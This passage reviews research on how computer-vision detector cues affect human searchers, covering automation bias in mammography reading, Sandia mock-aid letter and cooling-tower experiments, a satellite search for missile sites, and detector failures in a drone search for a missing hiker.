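### Eye movements with other learned detectors

Eckstein's laboratory later found clearer evidence that boxes from a neural network narrow people's search. Klein, Karmakar and colleagues (2024), in *Greater benefits of deep learning-based computer-aided detection systems for finding small signals*, had 16 students look for simulated cancers in artificial breast scans. Some trials showed a single picture, and others showed a stack of 64 slices that the student scrolled through. The network's boxes marked 31 of the 40 targets of each kind.

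The boxes helped students most when they searched the stacks for tiny specks. Search errors fell from 19.7% of targets to 7.0%, and the hit rate rose from 71% to 89% without a rise in false alarms. In single pictures, students rarely overlooked a speck even without boxes, so there were few search errors to prevent, and the fall from 5.6% to 1.7% was not statistically significant. Search errors didn't change in the weapons experiment either. One reason may be that twenty people in one picture are few enough to look at individually, whereas a large satellite photograph is more like the stack.

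But students also looked at less of the image when they had boxes. In the search for specks, the area they examined fell from 14% to 9% of the stack and from 58% to 44% of the single picture. Klein and colleagues don't report results separately for the nine specks that had no box. In the stacks, students with boxes missed an average of 4.3 of the 40 specks. If all the misses were among those nine, students found just over half of the nine, compared with 71% of all specks when they searched without boxes. The boxes could therefore have made students anywhere from no worse to substantially worse at finding the unboxed specks.

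Students who explored the stacks less tended to gain more from the boxes (correlation −0.53). This suggests that the benefit depends on whether the aid makes up for a particular weakness, rather than on whether the observer is better or worse than the detector overall. With only 16 people, though, the true correlation could be close to zero, and the researchers found no such relationship for larger targets.

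Radiologists' search can also narrow. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, found that radiologists reading mammograms with an aid looked longer at suspicious areas, covered less of the breast and were more accurate. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found that three radiologists reading chest X-rays covered about ten percentage points more of the lungs when boxes marked suspected nodules. With boxes, they also took 4.9 seconds longer per image, looked at correctly marked nodules 1.3 seconds sooner and for longer, and identified more of these nodules. However, they always read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so they may have searched less the second time because the images were familiar.

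The boxes in that experiment came from a mock aid, and the researchers chose at random which nodules to leave unmarked. On the 12 images with an unmarked nodule and no false box, one radiologist was right 17% of the time with the aid and 67% without it. The other two did slightly better with it. The first radiologist was also the most misled by false boxes on healthy lungs, and searched the smallest part of the lungs in both sessions. Twelve images are too few for precise estimates, but averaging the three radiologists' results would hide how differently they used the aid.

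In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured how a commercial learned detector's mistakes affected the people using it, which the weapons experiment did not. Ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms without the detector and again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the detector had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. On 14 healthy cases it had wrongly marked, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

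The first result agrees with the older finding about uncued targets. The second goes against the finding about false cues, but most readers had already misjudged these healthy cases without the aid, so the marks had little room to increase false alarms. The marks also carried scores, and a low score may have reassured readers, much as a blue box could have reassured someone looking for weapons. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, shows a healthy case with marks scored between 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly reported it without the aid, and two did with the aid.

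Both changes could also have happened because readers became more reluctant to report cancer in the second reading. In z units, detected cancers fell by about 0.8 and false alarms by about 0.5, so greater caution could account for much of the drop in detections without any special effect on the cancers that the detector missed. The design can't separate this caution from the effect of the aid, because every reader worked without the aid first.

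The eye-tracking figures are averages over whole cases, so they can't show whether readers never looked at the missed cancers or looked at them and judged them harmless. Readers made slightly fewer fixations per second on the cases with missed cancers, 0.44 compared with 0.47. Fixations were also about 0.02 seconds shorter with the aid on one group of cases. Taib and colleagues identify this group in their abstract as the falsely marked cases, but AuntMinnie reports that it was the cases with missed cancers.

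## Experiments that plant chosen errors in a detector's output

A mock aid lets experimenters choose how often it errs and in what way, as well as assign errors at random so that uncued targets are no harder on average than cued ones. They can make it wrong on exactly one image in ten, for example, with half of its errors missed targets and half false cues. An accurate real detector may make too few errors to study. Experimenters can also change the rate of one kind of error without changing the other, which they can't do by moving a real detector's threshold.

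A drawback is that planted errors may not resemble a real network's errors. A network tends to repeat a mistake on similar pictures, so a regular user might learn to anticipate some of its errors, which isn't possible when errors are planted at random. Planted errors also fall evenly on easy and hard targets, so they can give a misleading estimate of the harm. Suppose people in a mock-aid experiment find 52% of uncued targets, compared with 74% without an aid. That is a loss of 22 percentage points, or about three in ten of the targets they would have found unaided. If a real network missed mostly hard targets, which people find only 40% of the time unaided, the same proportional loss would be 12 points. If it missed targets that nearly everyone sees, the loss would be closer to 30 points.

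Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US Department of Energy, has run a series of mock-aid experiments for nuclear safeguards, which check whether countries use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. In *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues explain that inspectors and analysts now have more data than they can review without algorithms.

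### A missed target with a false cue elsewhere

In most of the Sandia experiments, people did a laboratory search task, looking for a T with an exactly centred crossbar among near-Ts with off-centre crossbars on a cloudy grey background. Gastelum (2020) describes the first experiment. The research used no algorithms, and the mock aid had five kinds of display: a box, a heat map or a shaded mask on the image, and a histogram or a line of text beside it.

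The accuracy figures below also appear in later slides by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2020), *Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users*. The times are averages for correct answers.

| | Correct answers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| T present, no aid | 74% | 4.3 s |
| T present, aid marked it | over 90% | under 2.9 s |
| T present, aid silent | 75% | about the same as with no aid |
| T present, aid marked a near-T | about 68% | 4.9 s |
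| No T, no aid | 91% | 5.9 s |
| No T, aid silent | about 91% | 6.0 s |
| No T, aid marked a near-T | about 91% | 6.2 s |

People did as well as they would have without the aid when it missed a T and marked nothing, or when it put a false cue on an image with no T. They did worse only when it missed a T and marked something else in the same image.

This combined error matters most for analysts because practical aids usually miss targets this way. An aid that produces several false cues per image seldom leaves an image unmarked. All the launchers that the 1997 radar aid missed were in images with four false cues, and the restaurant network drew at least two boxes on every photograph. The combined error can also lead an analyst who accepts the false cue to report a harmless object and leave the real target undiscovered.

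The experiment understates this damage because people only had to answer whether a T was present. Someone who mistook the marked near-T for a T answered "present", which counted as correct. So at most 68% of people actually found the T, and probably fewer.

The evidence for the drop is weak. The drop is only six percentage points, and the slides give neither a sample size nor a statistical test for it. One of Gastelum's slides also gives the unaided figure as 71% instead of 74%, which would halve the drop.

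The aid in this experiment was also very inaccurate. Only two of its seven kinds of output were correct. If all seven appeared equally often, the aid was right on two images in seven, so people had little reason to treat a lack of detections as evidence that no target was present. This may be why the lack of detections did no harm.

### Missed targets with a more accurate aid

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five more experiments with the same kind of search. Online workers were paid two dollars each to judge 120 images of ten letters. A T appeared in 60% of the images (two thirds in the third experiment). The researchers built the images in matched sets, where a T in one image had the same position and shade as a near-T in another, so that no condition had harder targets.

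In the first experiment, 37 people worked without an aid. They were right on 80% of the images and found about 74% of the Ts. They did significantly better on images without a T, by about 0.6 standard deviations.

In the second experiment, 208 people saw boxes from a mock aid that was right on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of images, with about 35 people at each level. The aid's errors were split equally among silent misses, false cues on images without a T, and combined errors. People's accuracy rose steadily with the aid's, from 87% with the worst aid to 97% with the best. The aid's accuracy explains about 30% of the variation between people, which is a large effect. This percentage is calculated from the published F statistic.

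Performance on the images where the aid was wrong followed a different pattern:

| | No aid | Aid 70% accurate | Aid 80% accurate | Aid 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images: correct answers | 80% | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| Aid silent about a T: T found | 74% | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| False cue, no T: correctly rejected | about 90% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

People using the aid were less likely to find a T it had missed than people without an aid were to find any T. The researchers had matched the images, so the difference can't be due to the missed targets being harder to find. The result supports the older finding about uncued targets, and the sample was larger than in most of the earlier experiments.

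As in the letter search by Moher and colleagues, some of this behaviour was sensible, because an image without a box was much less likely to contain a T with the better aid. Based on the numbers of images in the design, the chance was one in four with the 70% aid and one in twelve with the 90% aid.

False cues did little harm unless the aid was very accurate. People rejected false cues significantly less often with the 95% aid than with the 50% aid, by about half a standard deviation, although each person using the 95% aid saw only two false cues. Anyone who looks at the letter in the box can tell whether it is a T, so people who accepted a false cue had probably stopped checking.

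Matzen and colleagues also asked people to estimate the aid's accuracy. Among those with the 50% aid, people who overestimated its accuracy were right on 67% of the images where it had erred, compared with 85% for those who estimated correctly. Misplaced confidence may have made them careless, but people who overlook an aid's errors will also think it more accurate.

The researchers conclude that even an aid that is right half the time helps, because people using it scored 87% and people working alone scored 80%. The comparison is unfair because the second experiment used only workers with a "master" qualification, which Amazon's online labour market gives for consistently good work, and the unaided experiment didn't. Masters might have scored 87% without any boxes. This difference in workers probably also makes the harm from silent misses look smaller than it was, since masters working alone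 might have found more than 74% of the Ts.

Another comparison is with someone who copies the aid, answering "present" whenever there is a box. Combined errors don't lower this person's score, because "present" is the right answer. Copying would score 80%, 87%, 93% and 97% with the 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% aids. The masters scored 91%, 93%, 96% and 97%, so their own searching added eleven points with the 70% aid and nothing with the 95% aid. In the fourth and fifth experiments, ordinary workers used the same images and scored 86% to 89% with the 80% aid and 91% to 94% with the 90% aid, about the same as copying would have scored.

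### Aids that make only one kind of error

The third experiment had 587 participants in 18 groups of about 33. In nine groups, the aid made only one kind of error:

| | Aid 70% accurate | Aid 80% accurate | Aid 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only silent misses: T found | 48% | 43% | 37% |
| Only false cues: correctly rejected | 78% | 74% | 64% |

The type of error explains about 11% of the variation between people in their accuracy on images where the aid erred. People accepted false cues faster than they rejected them, which suggests that they didn't look closely before accepting. With silent misses, they took about as long whether they found the T or not, so many had evidently searched for it and failed.

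The figures for silent misses are far below the unaided 74%, but they exaggerate the harm. Matzen and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 60% overall or failed several attention checks. A careless worker is likely to fail this screening without an aid, but can pass with one by copying the boxes. The researchers excluded 21 of 58 people in the unaided group and only about one in eight in the aided groups, so the aided groups contained more people who weren't trying.

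The published standard deviations support this. In one group of the fourth experiment, people rejected an average of 41% of the false cues, with a standard deviation of 48 percentage points. That is almost the largest standard deviation possible for scores between 0% and 100%, so nearly everyone in the group must have rejected almost all the false cues or accepted almost all of them.

Groups whose aid made only combined errors did significantly better on the aid's errors than groups with silent misses, and about as well as groups with false cues. This seems to reverse the 2020 result, in which the combined error was the worst.

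However, accidental correct answers could account for the whole difference. In the groups with only combined errors, someone who copied the boxes would score 100%, because every image with a box contained a T. People in these groups scored 87%, 93% and 94% overall. If they were right on about 97% of the images where the aid was correct, as people in the other groups were, they must have been right on roughly 70% of the combined errors. In the groups with only false cues, people accepted an average of 28% of them. If people accepted the same share of wrong boxes here, they actually found the T in only about 42% of the combined errors, close to the 43% average for silent misses.

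This estimate is rough, but it means the published results don't show whether combined errors are milder or worse than silent ones. Researchers could settle the question by having people click on the target, as the observers did in the 1997 radar experiment.

The proportions that the experimenters chose also made combined errors easier to overcome. In the second experiment, false cues and combined errors were equally common, so a participant who checked a box and found a near-T had a strong reason to keep searching: there was an even chance that a T was elsewhere in the image. Analysts have less reason to, because real targets are rare and an image with a false cue will usually contain no target. A mock aid lets researchers set these chances precisely, but results from one set of chances may not hold for another.

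In the other nine groups, the aid made both silent misses and false cues. With the 90% aid, people rejected 89% of the false cues when two thirds of its errors were false cues, but only 50% when one third were. They also found more of the uncued Ts when false cues made up the larger share of errors (44% compared with 26%), though this difference was not significant (p = 0.08). Matzen and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes keep people alert to the less obvious ones. But with the 70% aid, people rejected fewer of the false cues when these made up two thirds of the errors (58%) than when they made up one third (69%), so the idea needs a direct test.

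### Setting the threshold to favour false cues

People corrected false cues more often than missed targets, so the Sandia team advises developers to lower detectors' thresholds and accept more false cues. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues add in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* that safeguards analysts can pass a doubtful cue to a colleague, who may dismiss it, whereas nobody reviews a target that went unnoticed.

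The third experiment partly supports this advice. With the 70% aid, people were right on 91% of all images when its only errors were false cues and 83% when its only errors were silent misses. But the experiment traded one missed target for one false cue, in images that never had more than one box. Real detectors usually add many more false cues for each miss they avoid, as the restaurant network did. The 2024 paper is more cautious than the earlier advice, since Matzen and colleagues accept that too many false cues can also harm performance and that the right balance depends on the task.

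### Instructions and warnings

The fourth and fifth experiments tested whether instructions could make people notice more of the aid's errors. They had 303 and 300 participants and used the 70%, 80% and 90% aids. The percentages reported here are averages across the three aids.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers told one group that images with a T mattered most and another that images without a T mattered most. They told a third group to classify every image as well as they could. The third group found 26% of the Ts that the aid did not mark. The group told that images without a T mattered most found 42%, a significant improvement, apparently because they searched the unmarked images more carefully. The group told that images with a T mattered most found 31%, which was not a significant improvement. The instructions had a small effect, explaining about 3% of the variation between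 people, and did not significantly change how often people rejected false cues.

In the fifth experiment, the researchers warned people directly about the aid's errors. People warned about missed targets found 31% of the uncued Ts. People warned about false cues rejected 47% of them, while those given a general warning to watch for any error rejected 59%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People given the general warning did better than those given the general instruction in the fourth experiment, who rejected 43% of false cues and found 26% of uncued Ts. Within the fifth experiment, the kind of warning made no significant difference to how many uncued Ts people found.

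A specific warning may be too easy to agree with and then ignore. Matzen and colleagues point out that their participants had little motivation to do well, and propose paying people for each error they catch. Participants also received no feedback during the task, so they could not tell when they had overlooked uncued Ts.

### Results that changed between the slides and the paper

The Sandia team presented its results several times before publishing them, and some of the conclusions changed, most importantly on whether silent misses do harm. The 2020 slides reported no harm from them. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) reported that silent misses and combined errors both significantly lowered accuracy, however accurate the aid was, and the 2024 paper also found that people did worse with both. The later figures don't correct the 2020 ones, because they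 come from different experiments with mostly more accurate aids. The results might differ because people rely less on an aid that is usually wrong.

The claim that people notice fewer errors as an aid improves became weaker. Gastelum and colleagues write in their safeguards paper that it held in two experiments, but the decline was not statistically significant in the published analysis of the second, where the aid made one kind of error. In the fifth experiment, people rejected significantly fewer false cues with the 70% aid than with the better ones, the opposite of what the claim predicts. The experiment with masters is still the best evidence for the claim.

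In a slide from *When Does Seeing Become Believing?*, Matzen (2022) describes wrong output as harmless to experts, "just like in T&L task". The 2024 paper's results for silent misses contradict this comparison.

Other changes are small. The unaided detection rate for Ts was 74% in 2020, 72% in the safeguards paper and about 74% in 2024. Matzen reports 210 participants for the experiment with masters, while the 2024 paper lists 216 after exclusions in its text and 208 in its table. The published statistics are consistent with 208.

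### Cooling towers, novices and experts

In a second task, the Sandia team tested whether the results would carry over from letters to pictures that safeguards analysts might see. People looked at photographs of real structures and decided whether each contained a hyperboloid cooling tower, the wide, curved kind with a narrow waist that many nuclear power stations have. The other pictures showed smokestacks, windmills or plumes of steam from a hidden source. A mock aid was right on 80% of the pictures.

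Divis, Howell and colleagues (2022), in *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, compared the two searches and found that the presence of the aid and the type of error affected people differently in each search. They recommend testing an aid in the setting where people will use it, especially if the targets are vague or poorly defined.

In the letter search, the aid had improved accuracy on images without a target. *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML*, a set of slides from the same team (Gastelum, Divis and colleagues, 2021), reports that the aid reduced accuracy on photographs without a cooling tower. One reason was that false cues harmed performance in judging towers, although they had hardly affected people judging letters with an aid of similar accuracy.

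Many participants probably deferred to the aid because they didn't know exactly what a hyperboloid tower looks like. They could still be unsure no matter how long they looked at the structure in the box. Warden and colleagues found the same weakness with lookalike objects.

Gastelum and colleagues report that the combined error appeared to do less harm with towers than with letters. This may again be because someone who accepts the false cue still answers the yes-or-no question correctly.

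To test the role of expertise, the team gave the photographs to a small number of nuclear fuel specialists at Sandia and compared their performance with that of online workers. The online workers gained more from correct cues but made more mistakes when the aid was wrong than when they had no aid. The specialists also gained from correct cues and, as Gastelum and colleagues report, did no worse with a wrong output than with none. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues add in the programme's final report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, that novices relied on the aid more than experts did for the most difficult towers.

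Knowing the subject probably protects people against false cues, because it lets them check the cues. The evidence that it protects them against missed targets is much weaker. A moderate loss can easily go undetected in a small group. The specialists were also in a colleague's study, while most of the novices were online workers, so the two groups may have differed in effort as well as knowledge. Experience did not clearly protect the breast-screening readers in the study by Taib and colleagues.

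### Boxes in the wrong place

The Sandia aid either boxed a letter exactly or didn't box it at all. Real detectors also put boxes partly off their targets. People seldom make this error, because they can normally point accurately at a target they have seen. De Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024) tested how these misplaced boxes affect users in *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*

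Online workers counted the sea creatures in 30 aquarium photographs, with about 36 people for each of seven versions of the pictures. The researchers started with correct boxes and altered them to create three kinds of error. For misplaced boxes, they moved each box until its overlap with the correct position, divided by the total area the two positions covered, was 0.5. A box moved straight sideways reaches this value after a third of its width. For extra boxes, they doubled the number by adding boxes at random places, so only half of the boxes marked a creature (50% precision). For missing boxes, they deleted half of the boxes, leaving half of the creatures unmarked (50% recall).

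The error is the average difference between a person's count and the true number. Trust is a questionnaire score out of 100.

| | Error | Time per image | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 3.7 | 18.6 s | – |
| Correct boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 s | 64 |
| Misplaced boxes | 1.3 | 29.7 s | 63 |
| Extra boxes (50% precision) | 2.5 | 21.9 s | 29 |
| Missing boxes (50% recall) | 2.2 | 17.9 s | 24 |

Misplaced boxes slowed people down by almost 13 seconds per image but did not make them less accurate or less trusting. De Witte and colleagues think people were slower because they had to count more carefully. This delay would be a serious problem for an analyst with thousands of images, even if every answer were right.

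People counted significantly worse with extra or missing boxes than with correct ones. They still did better than with no boxes, by about 0.4 standard deviations with extra boxes and 0.5 with missing ones. They had very little trust in the aids that made these errors, so a low trust score doesn't mean that an aid isn't helping.

The error measure ignores the direction of a miscount, so the results don't show whether people counted too many or too few. But the sizes of the errors show that people did more than count boxes. Someone who only counted boxes would be off by the full number of creatures when the boxes were doubled, and by half that number when half the boxes were missing. The actual errors were nearly equal in the two cases. People probably dismissed many of the extra boxes, which often surrounded only water, and found some of the unmarked creatures themselves.

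The researchers also replaced the boxes with red dots at the centre of each animal. The average error fell to 0.7, significantly below the 1.5 with correct boxes, perhaps because overlapping boxes create extra rectangles that people can mistake for marks. When the researchers moved the dots by the same distance as the boxes, the error rose to 1.5, but people took only 18.5 seconds, significantly less than with misplaced boxes. A slightly misplaced dot usually still touches the animal, while a misplaced box visibly cuts through it.

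Counting is an unusually weak test of the effect of misplaced boxes, because a box in the wrong place still adds one to the total. An analyst who has to identify which of two adjacent vehicles is the launcher, or report its coordinates, needs the box in the right place.

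## Detectors in real searches for missile sites and missing people

Most images in the Sandia letter searches contained a target, but an analyst may have to search thousands of square kilometres that hold only a few targets. Researchers at the University of Missouri tested an aid under those conditions in 2017. They searched satellite photographs of about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites, which are bases for firing missiles at aircraft. The area held 16 sites, including two that the researchers didn't know about at the start.

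A site usually has four to six launch pads in a ring or half-ring around a command post. The pattern can be up to about 250 metres across, and it stays visible after the launchers have driven away.

### How the network's candidates reached reviewers

The researchers trained a convolutional network on pictures of 94 sites elsewhere in China and of the ground five kilometres from each one. They shifted, flipped and rotated these pictures to produce almost 4.5 million training examples. The network then scored 19.7 million overlapping squares of the study area, each about 230 metres wide, and the software kept those that scored above 0.99. Neighbouring squares that passed usually showed the same object, so the software grouped them into clusters. It discarded any square with no passing neighbours and ranked the clusters by their combined scores. This left about 2,100 candidates covering 0.15%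 of the area.

Six people reviewed the candidates one at a time, starting with the highest ranked. The screen showed a box around the candidate in a large tile, with a closer view beside it, and the reviewer pressed one key to accept it or another to reject it. Four reviewers had never analysed satellite images. The other two had at least 1,000 hours of experience each, though one of them was an author of the study and had prepared the briefing materials.

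For comparison, three students searched the whole area without the network. They had 500 to 900 hours of experience in mapping from satellite images, but none with missile sites. They took 59.9 hours on average, which the researchers reduced to 57.2 because the network had skipped some low-resolution ground. The four novices reviewed the candidates in an average of 42.3 minutes, or about 1.2 seconds per candidate. The claimed gain of more than 80 times comes from dividing 57.2 hours by 42.3 minutes, which gives 81.

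People reviewing the network's candidates took 42 minutes to search the area and were 90% accurate. SpaceNews attributed both figures to the software, reporting that the computer had searched the area in that time and was as accurate as human analysts. The network needed up to six hours on a graphics processor for each of the ten parts of the area, after several hours spent preparing the images. Computer time costs much less than an analyst's time, but someone with new photographs would still wait well over 42 minutes for an answer.

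### What the 90% accuracy leaves out

The 90% is an F1 score, which combines recall (R, the share of real sites that people found) with precision (P, the share of accepted candidates that were real):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The novices had a recall of 85.9%, a precision of 94.8% and an average F1 score of 89.9%. The students who searched without the network had an average F1 score of 90.0%.

In counts, the four novices found a site in 55 of their 64 chances (16 each). They accepted only about three false candidates out of more than 8,000, probably because a ring of launch pads is easy to recognise and almost every candidate lacked one.

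Four of the nine misses were the same site, which no reviewer saw. The network gave it a score of 0.99999, but the software discarded it as an isolated detection because no neighbouring square passed the threshold. The other five misses were real sites that novices rejected, or 8% of the 60 they were shown. The two experienced reviewers accepted all 15 of the real sites they were shown and no false candidates.

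The researchers don't explain the five rejections. The novices may have worked too fast, got into the habit of pressing the reject key, or failed to recognise a faint set of pads. A group that reviewed the same candidates more slowly would have helped to separate these explanations.

The study also couldn't measure how the aid affected people's search for uncued targets, because reviewers could only accept or reject the candidates. In the letter searches described earlier, people with an aid found fewer of the uncued targets. Reviewers in this search couldn't find any target the network had missed, so the only protection against missed targets was the network's high hit rate.

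The accuracy comparison has other weaknesses. The aided and unaided groups were different people, and no novices searched without the network. With 16 sites, one more miss lowers a person's recall by six percentage points, so three or four people per group can't establish that the two methods are equally accurate. Everyone could also have missed some sites, although this is less likely because nine people searched by two different methods and none found a seventeenth. None of these problems could plausibly explain the difference in search time, which was 57 hours against 42 minutes.

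### Why rare targets make most cues false

Only 15 of the Missouri network's roughly 2,100 candidates were real sites, or one in 140. In the satellite search for restaurants, one box in twelve was correct. The Missouri rate was lower because the targets were much rarer, not because the network was less accurate.

If p is the share of squares that contain a target, H is the detector's hit rate and F is its false alarm rate, then the share of its detections that are correct is:

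pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

In the researchers' tests on labelled pictures, the network had a hit rate of 94.5% and a false alarm rate of 1.6% at the threshold they used. At those rates, 98% of its detections would be correct if half of the squares contained a site, but only 0.6%, or about one in 170, would be correct if one square in 10,000 did.

The network had a lower false alarm rate in the study area than on the test pictures. The test rate of 1.6% would have produced about 315,000 false detections across the area's 19.7 million squares, but only about 93,000 squares passed the threshold. Grouping them into clusters shortened the list to 2,100. If the same land had held 160 sites and the network had detected them equally well, the reviewers would have seen about 150 real sites among roughly 2,235 candidates, or one in 15.

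Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) tried to shorten the list in a follow-up on the same area, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*. They warn that many errors tire analysts and give them a poor opinion of the aid. A newer network cut the list to 354 candidates, made up of all 16 sites and 338 false ones.

They then trained further detectors to find the parts of a site: launch pads, missiles, launcher vehicles and groups of these vehicles. For each candidate, the software counted the parts detected within 150 metres, and a small neural network used the combined counts to decide whether to keep it. The network didn't require every part to be present, which is sensible because launchers often leave their sites. The best version that kept all 16 sites also kept 39 false candidates, so 29% of the remaining candidates were real sites, compared with less than 5% before.

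This result is probably somewhat optimistic, because Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations of parts, counts and methods and identified the best ones by their results on the same 16 sites. In a new region, the best combination might miss a site or keep more false candidates.

Another version kept only 11 false candidates but lost one of the 16 sites. An analyst might well prefer this list because more than half of its candidates are real, but would have no way of knowing that a site was missing. Nobody reviewed the shorter lists in the 2020 study, so it doesn't show whether people judge 55 candidates more carefully than 2,100. People would have more time for each candidate on a shorter list, but the Sandia experiments suggest that they become less likely to reject a false cue when nearly all the cues are right.

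### The search for Patricia Wu-Murad

Missile sites are large and share a pattern, whereas a missing hiker covers only a few pixels in a drone image, may be partly hidden by trees, and could be in any position and wearing clothes of any colour.

*Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Murphy and Manzini, 2023) describes the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, aged 60, who disappeared on 10 April 2023 while hiking a mountain trail in southern Nara, Japan. The authorities searched for three days with police officers, dogs and helicopters, but decided against drones because of the dense trees. Her family then brought in private teams from the United States, whose drones collected 98.9 gigabytes of photographs and video. These teams found no sign of her, by eye or with a program called Loc8. The family also asked for help from CRASAR, a group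 that specialises in rescue robots. It applied three computer-vision methods, which produced only four images that might show signs of a person. The private search ended on 30 May without finding her.

One of the methods was a learned detector that had done well on HERIDAL, a public collection of aerial photographs from mountain search exercises. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) gives its recall there as 84.0% and its precision as 78.6%. On 18,759 frames from the real search, neither this detector nor a program that looked for anomalies produced a useful lead. The detector missed members of the search team and marked bushes, rocks and branches as people. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) reports that false marks on tree limbs and rocks were particularly common in the field images.

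Nobody knows whether Wu-Murad appears in any of the frames, so the lack of a lead doesn't prove that the detector missed her. The searchers it missed are better evidence of its failures because they were certainly in view, but a few examples aren't enough to establish how often it missed people.

Even if the detector had performed as well as it did on the benchmark, the rarity of the target would have been a serious problem, because Wu-Murad could have appeared in only a handful of frames, or in none. The official HERIDAL test images show an average of 3.3 people each. With a recall of 84.0%, the detector would correctly mark about 2.8 of them, and with a precision of 78.6%, it would also make about 0.76 false marks per image. At the same rate, 18,759 frames would produce some 14,000 false marks.

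Some benchmark results are also too high because the test images resemble the training images. Venkat and Anjali found that in one modified release of HERIDAL, 66 of the 103 test images were identical to training images. In a separate collection of infrared drone images, their small detector found 32.7% of people when the test images came from the same recordings as the training images, but only 12.3% when they came from different recordings. They describe this comparison as exploratory, and it doesn't show that the Wu-Murad detector's 84.0% was inflated. But a search team always works with new recordings, so the lower figure is more relevant.

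Detectors also performed poorly in a study after the Wu-Murad search, which Venkat and Anjali cite. Nathan and colleagues used colour photographs that police had taken from about 300 metres above a forest. More than 96% of the objects that anomaly detectors marked were false alarms, and a learned detector failed altogether.

Infrared sensors can do much better. Schedl and colleagues, also cited by Venkat and Anjali, combined infrared images taken along a drone's path to blur out the leaves and keep warm bodies visible. Their system found 38 of 42 people hidden under trees, with one false alert. But the drone flew at a height of 35 metres, moving about one metre per second, and eight flights covered only six hectares.

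### Detectors in new places, poor light and bad weather

Venkat and Anjali, who work for a company that develops such detectors, also tested a standard modern detector, YOLO11n, in places where nobody had tuned it. They set its confidence threshold at one HERIDAL location so that it would make 0.5 false detections per image. At 15 other locations, it made 0.87 per image and found 45% of the people. In an earlier run with the same method, it made 1.70 per image and found 53%. An operator who chooses a threshold for a tolerable number of false detections may therefore get two or three times as many at the next search.

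The researchers added a second network that rescored the 16 best candidates in each image. This raised recall from 45% to 54%, but its effect on false detections was too variable to call an improvement. At two images per second, the combined system would still make about 77 false detections per minute. Many of these would be repeat detections of the same rock in successive images, so there would be fewer separate alerts.

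They also filmed volunteers from a drone. At 117 metres, the best YOLO11n setup ranked a walker in red clothes among its 16 best candidates in 92% of the frames. It ranked a motionless person in earth-coloured clothes that highly in at most 7.5% of the frames, whether they were lying in the open, sitting by a tree or half hidden under branches. A bright vest raised this to as much as 100% from 90 metres, but only 33% from 117 metres. The footage shows just one or two people at one site, and clothing, height and posture varied together, so the exact percentages mean little. The poor results for motionless people are still worrying, because an injured hiker is unlikely to be moving.

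Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, tested three kinds of learned detector in simulated bad conditions. They darkened clear photographs or added smoke, dust, rain and blur, then measured the share of people that each detector still found at a fixed threshold. The table gives the range across the three detectors for the most severe version of each condition:

| | HERIDAL, high altitude | SARD, staged rescues filmed from lower down |
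|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | 0–6% | 78–86% |
| Motion blur | 0% | 33–48% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The most severe low-light setting kept 4.5% of the original light, which is comparable to dusk. The detectors already struggled at the mildest setting, which kept a third of the light. On the HERIDAL photographs at that setting, one detector found 45% of people, another found 5% and the third found nobody. The darkened pictures must therefore have contained usable information that the second and third detectors missed.

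The figures for rain and blur are weak evidence about altitude. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled the blur to the size of the whole picture, so it was 100 pixels long in HERIDAL but only 16 in SARD, although most people in both collections were between 32 and 96 pixels in size.

Simulated darkness also only approximates real darkness. The researchers ran one detector on 300 real drone photographs taken at dusk or at night, and it found two of 759 people. The photographs showed city scenes, unlike its training images, and there was no daytime comparison, so darkness may not be the only cause. Training on artificially darkened pictures raised recall in the worst simulated light from zero to between 6% and 19%. On the real photographs, the retrained detector found four people instead of two.

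A detector that fails in the dark usually misses people rather than putting boxes in the wrong place. The analyst sees the same unmarked frame whether the ground is empty or the detector has missed someone. Analysts can at least tell when it is dark, so an organisation could advise them to ignore a lack of boxes after sunset. It can't give similar advice about people the detector misses in good light for no visible reason.

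Glare raised one detector's false detections on the SARD pictures from 33 to 655, so an analyst would have many more false cues to check when reflections also make the pictures harder to read.

### What people miss in aerial images

Poor detectors could still be useful if they found the targets that people tend to miss. In *Benchmarking Human Performance for Visual Search of Aerial Images*, Rhodes, Cowley and colleagues (2021) measured which targets people miss. They showed online workers an example of an object, such as a helicopter or a storage tank, and asked them to mark every object of the same type in a satellite photograph. The 417 people in the first experiment missed 32% of the targets, and the 249 in the second missed 28%. About a third of the marks in the first experiment were wrong.

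Target size had the largest effect on what people found. They found more than 90% of targets that covered at least 100 by 100 pixels, but fewer than 80% of those smaller than 66 by 66, which were half of all the targets. They were also more likely to miss targets farther from the centre of the image, but distance from the centre explained less than 1% of the variation in what people found, while size explained 16%. In the second experiment, people were also more likely to miss targets that were blurred or had a different colour from the example.

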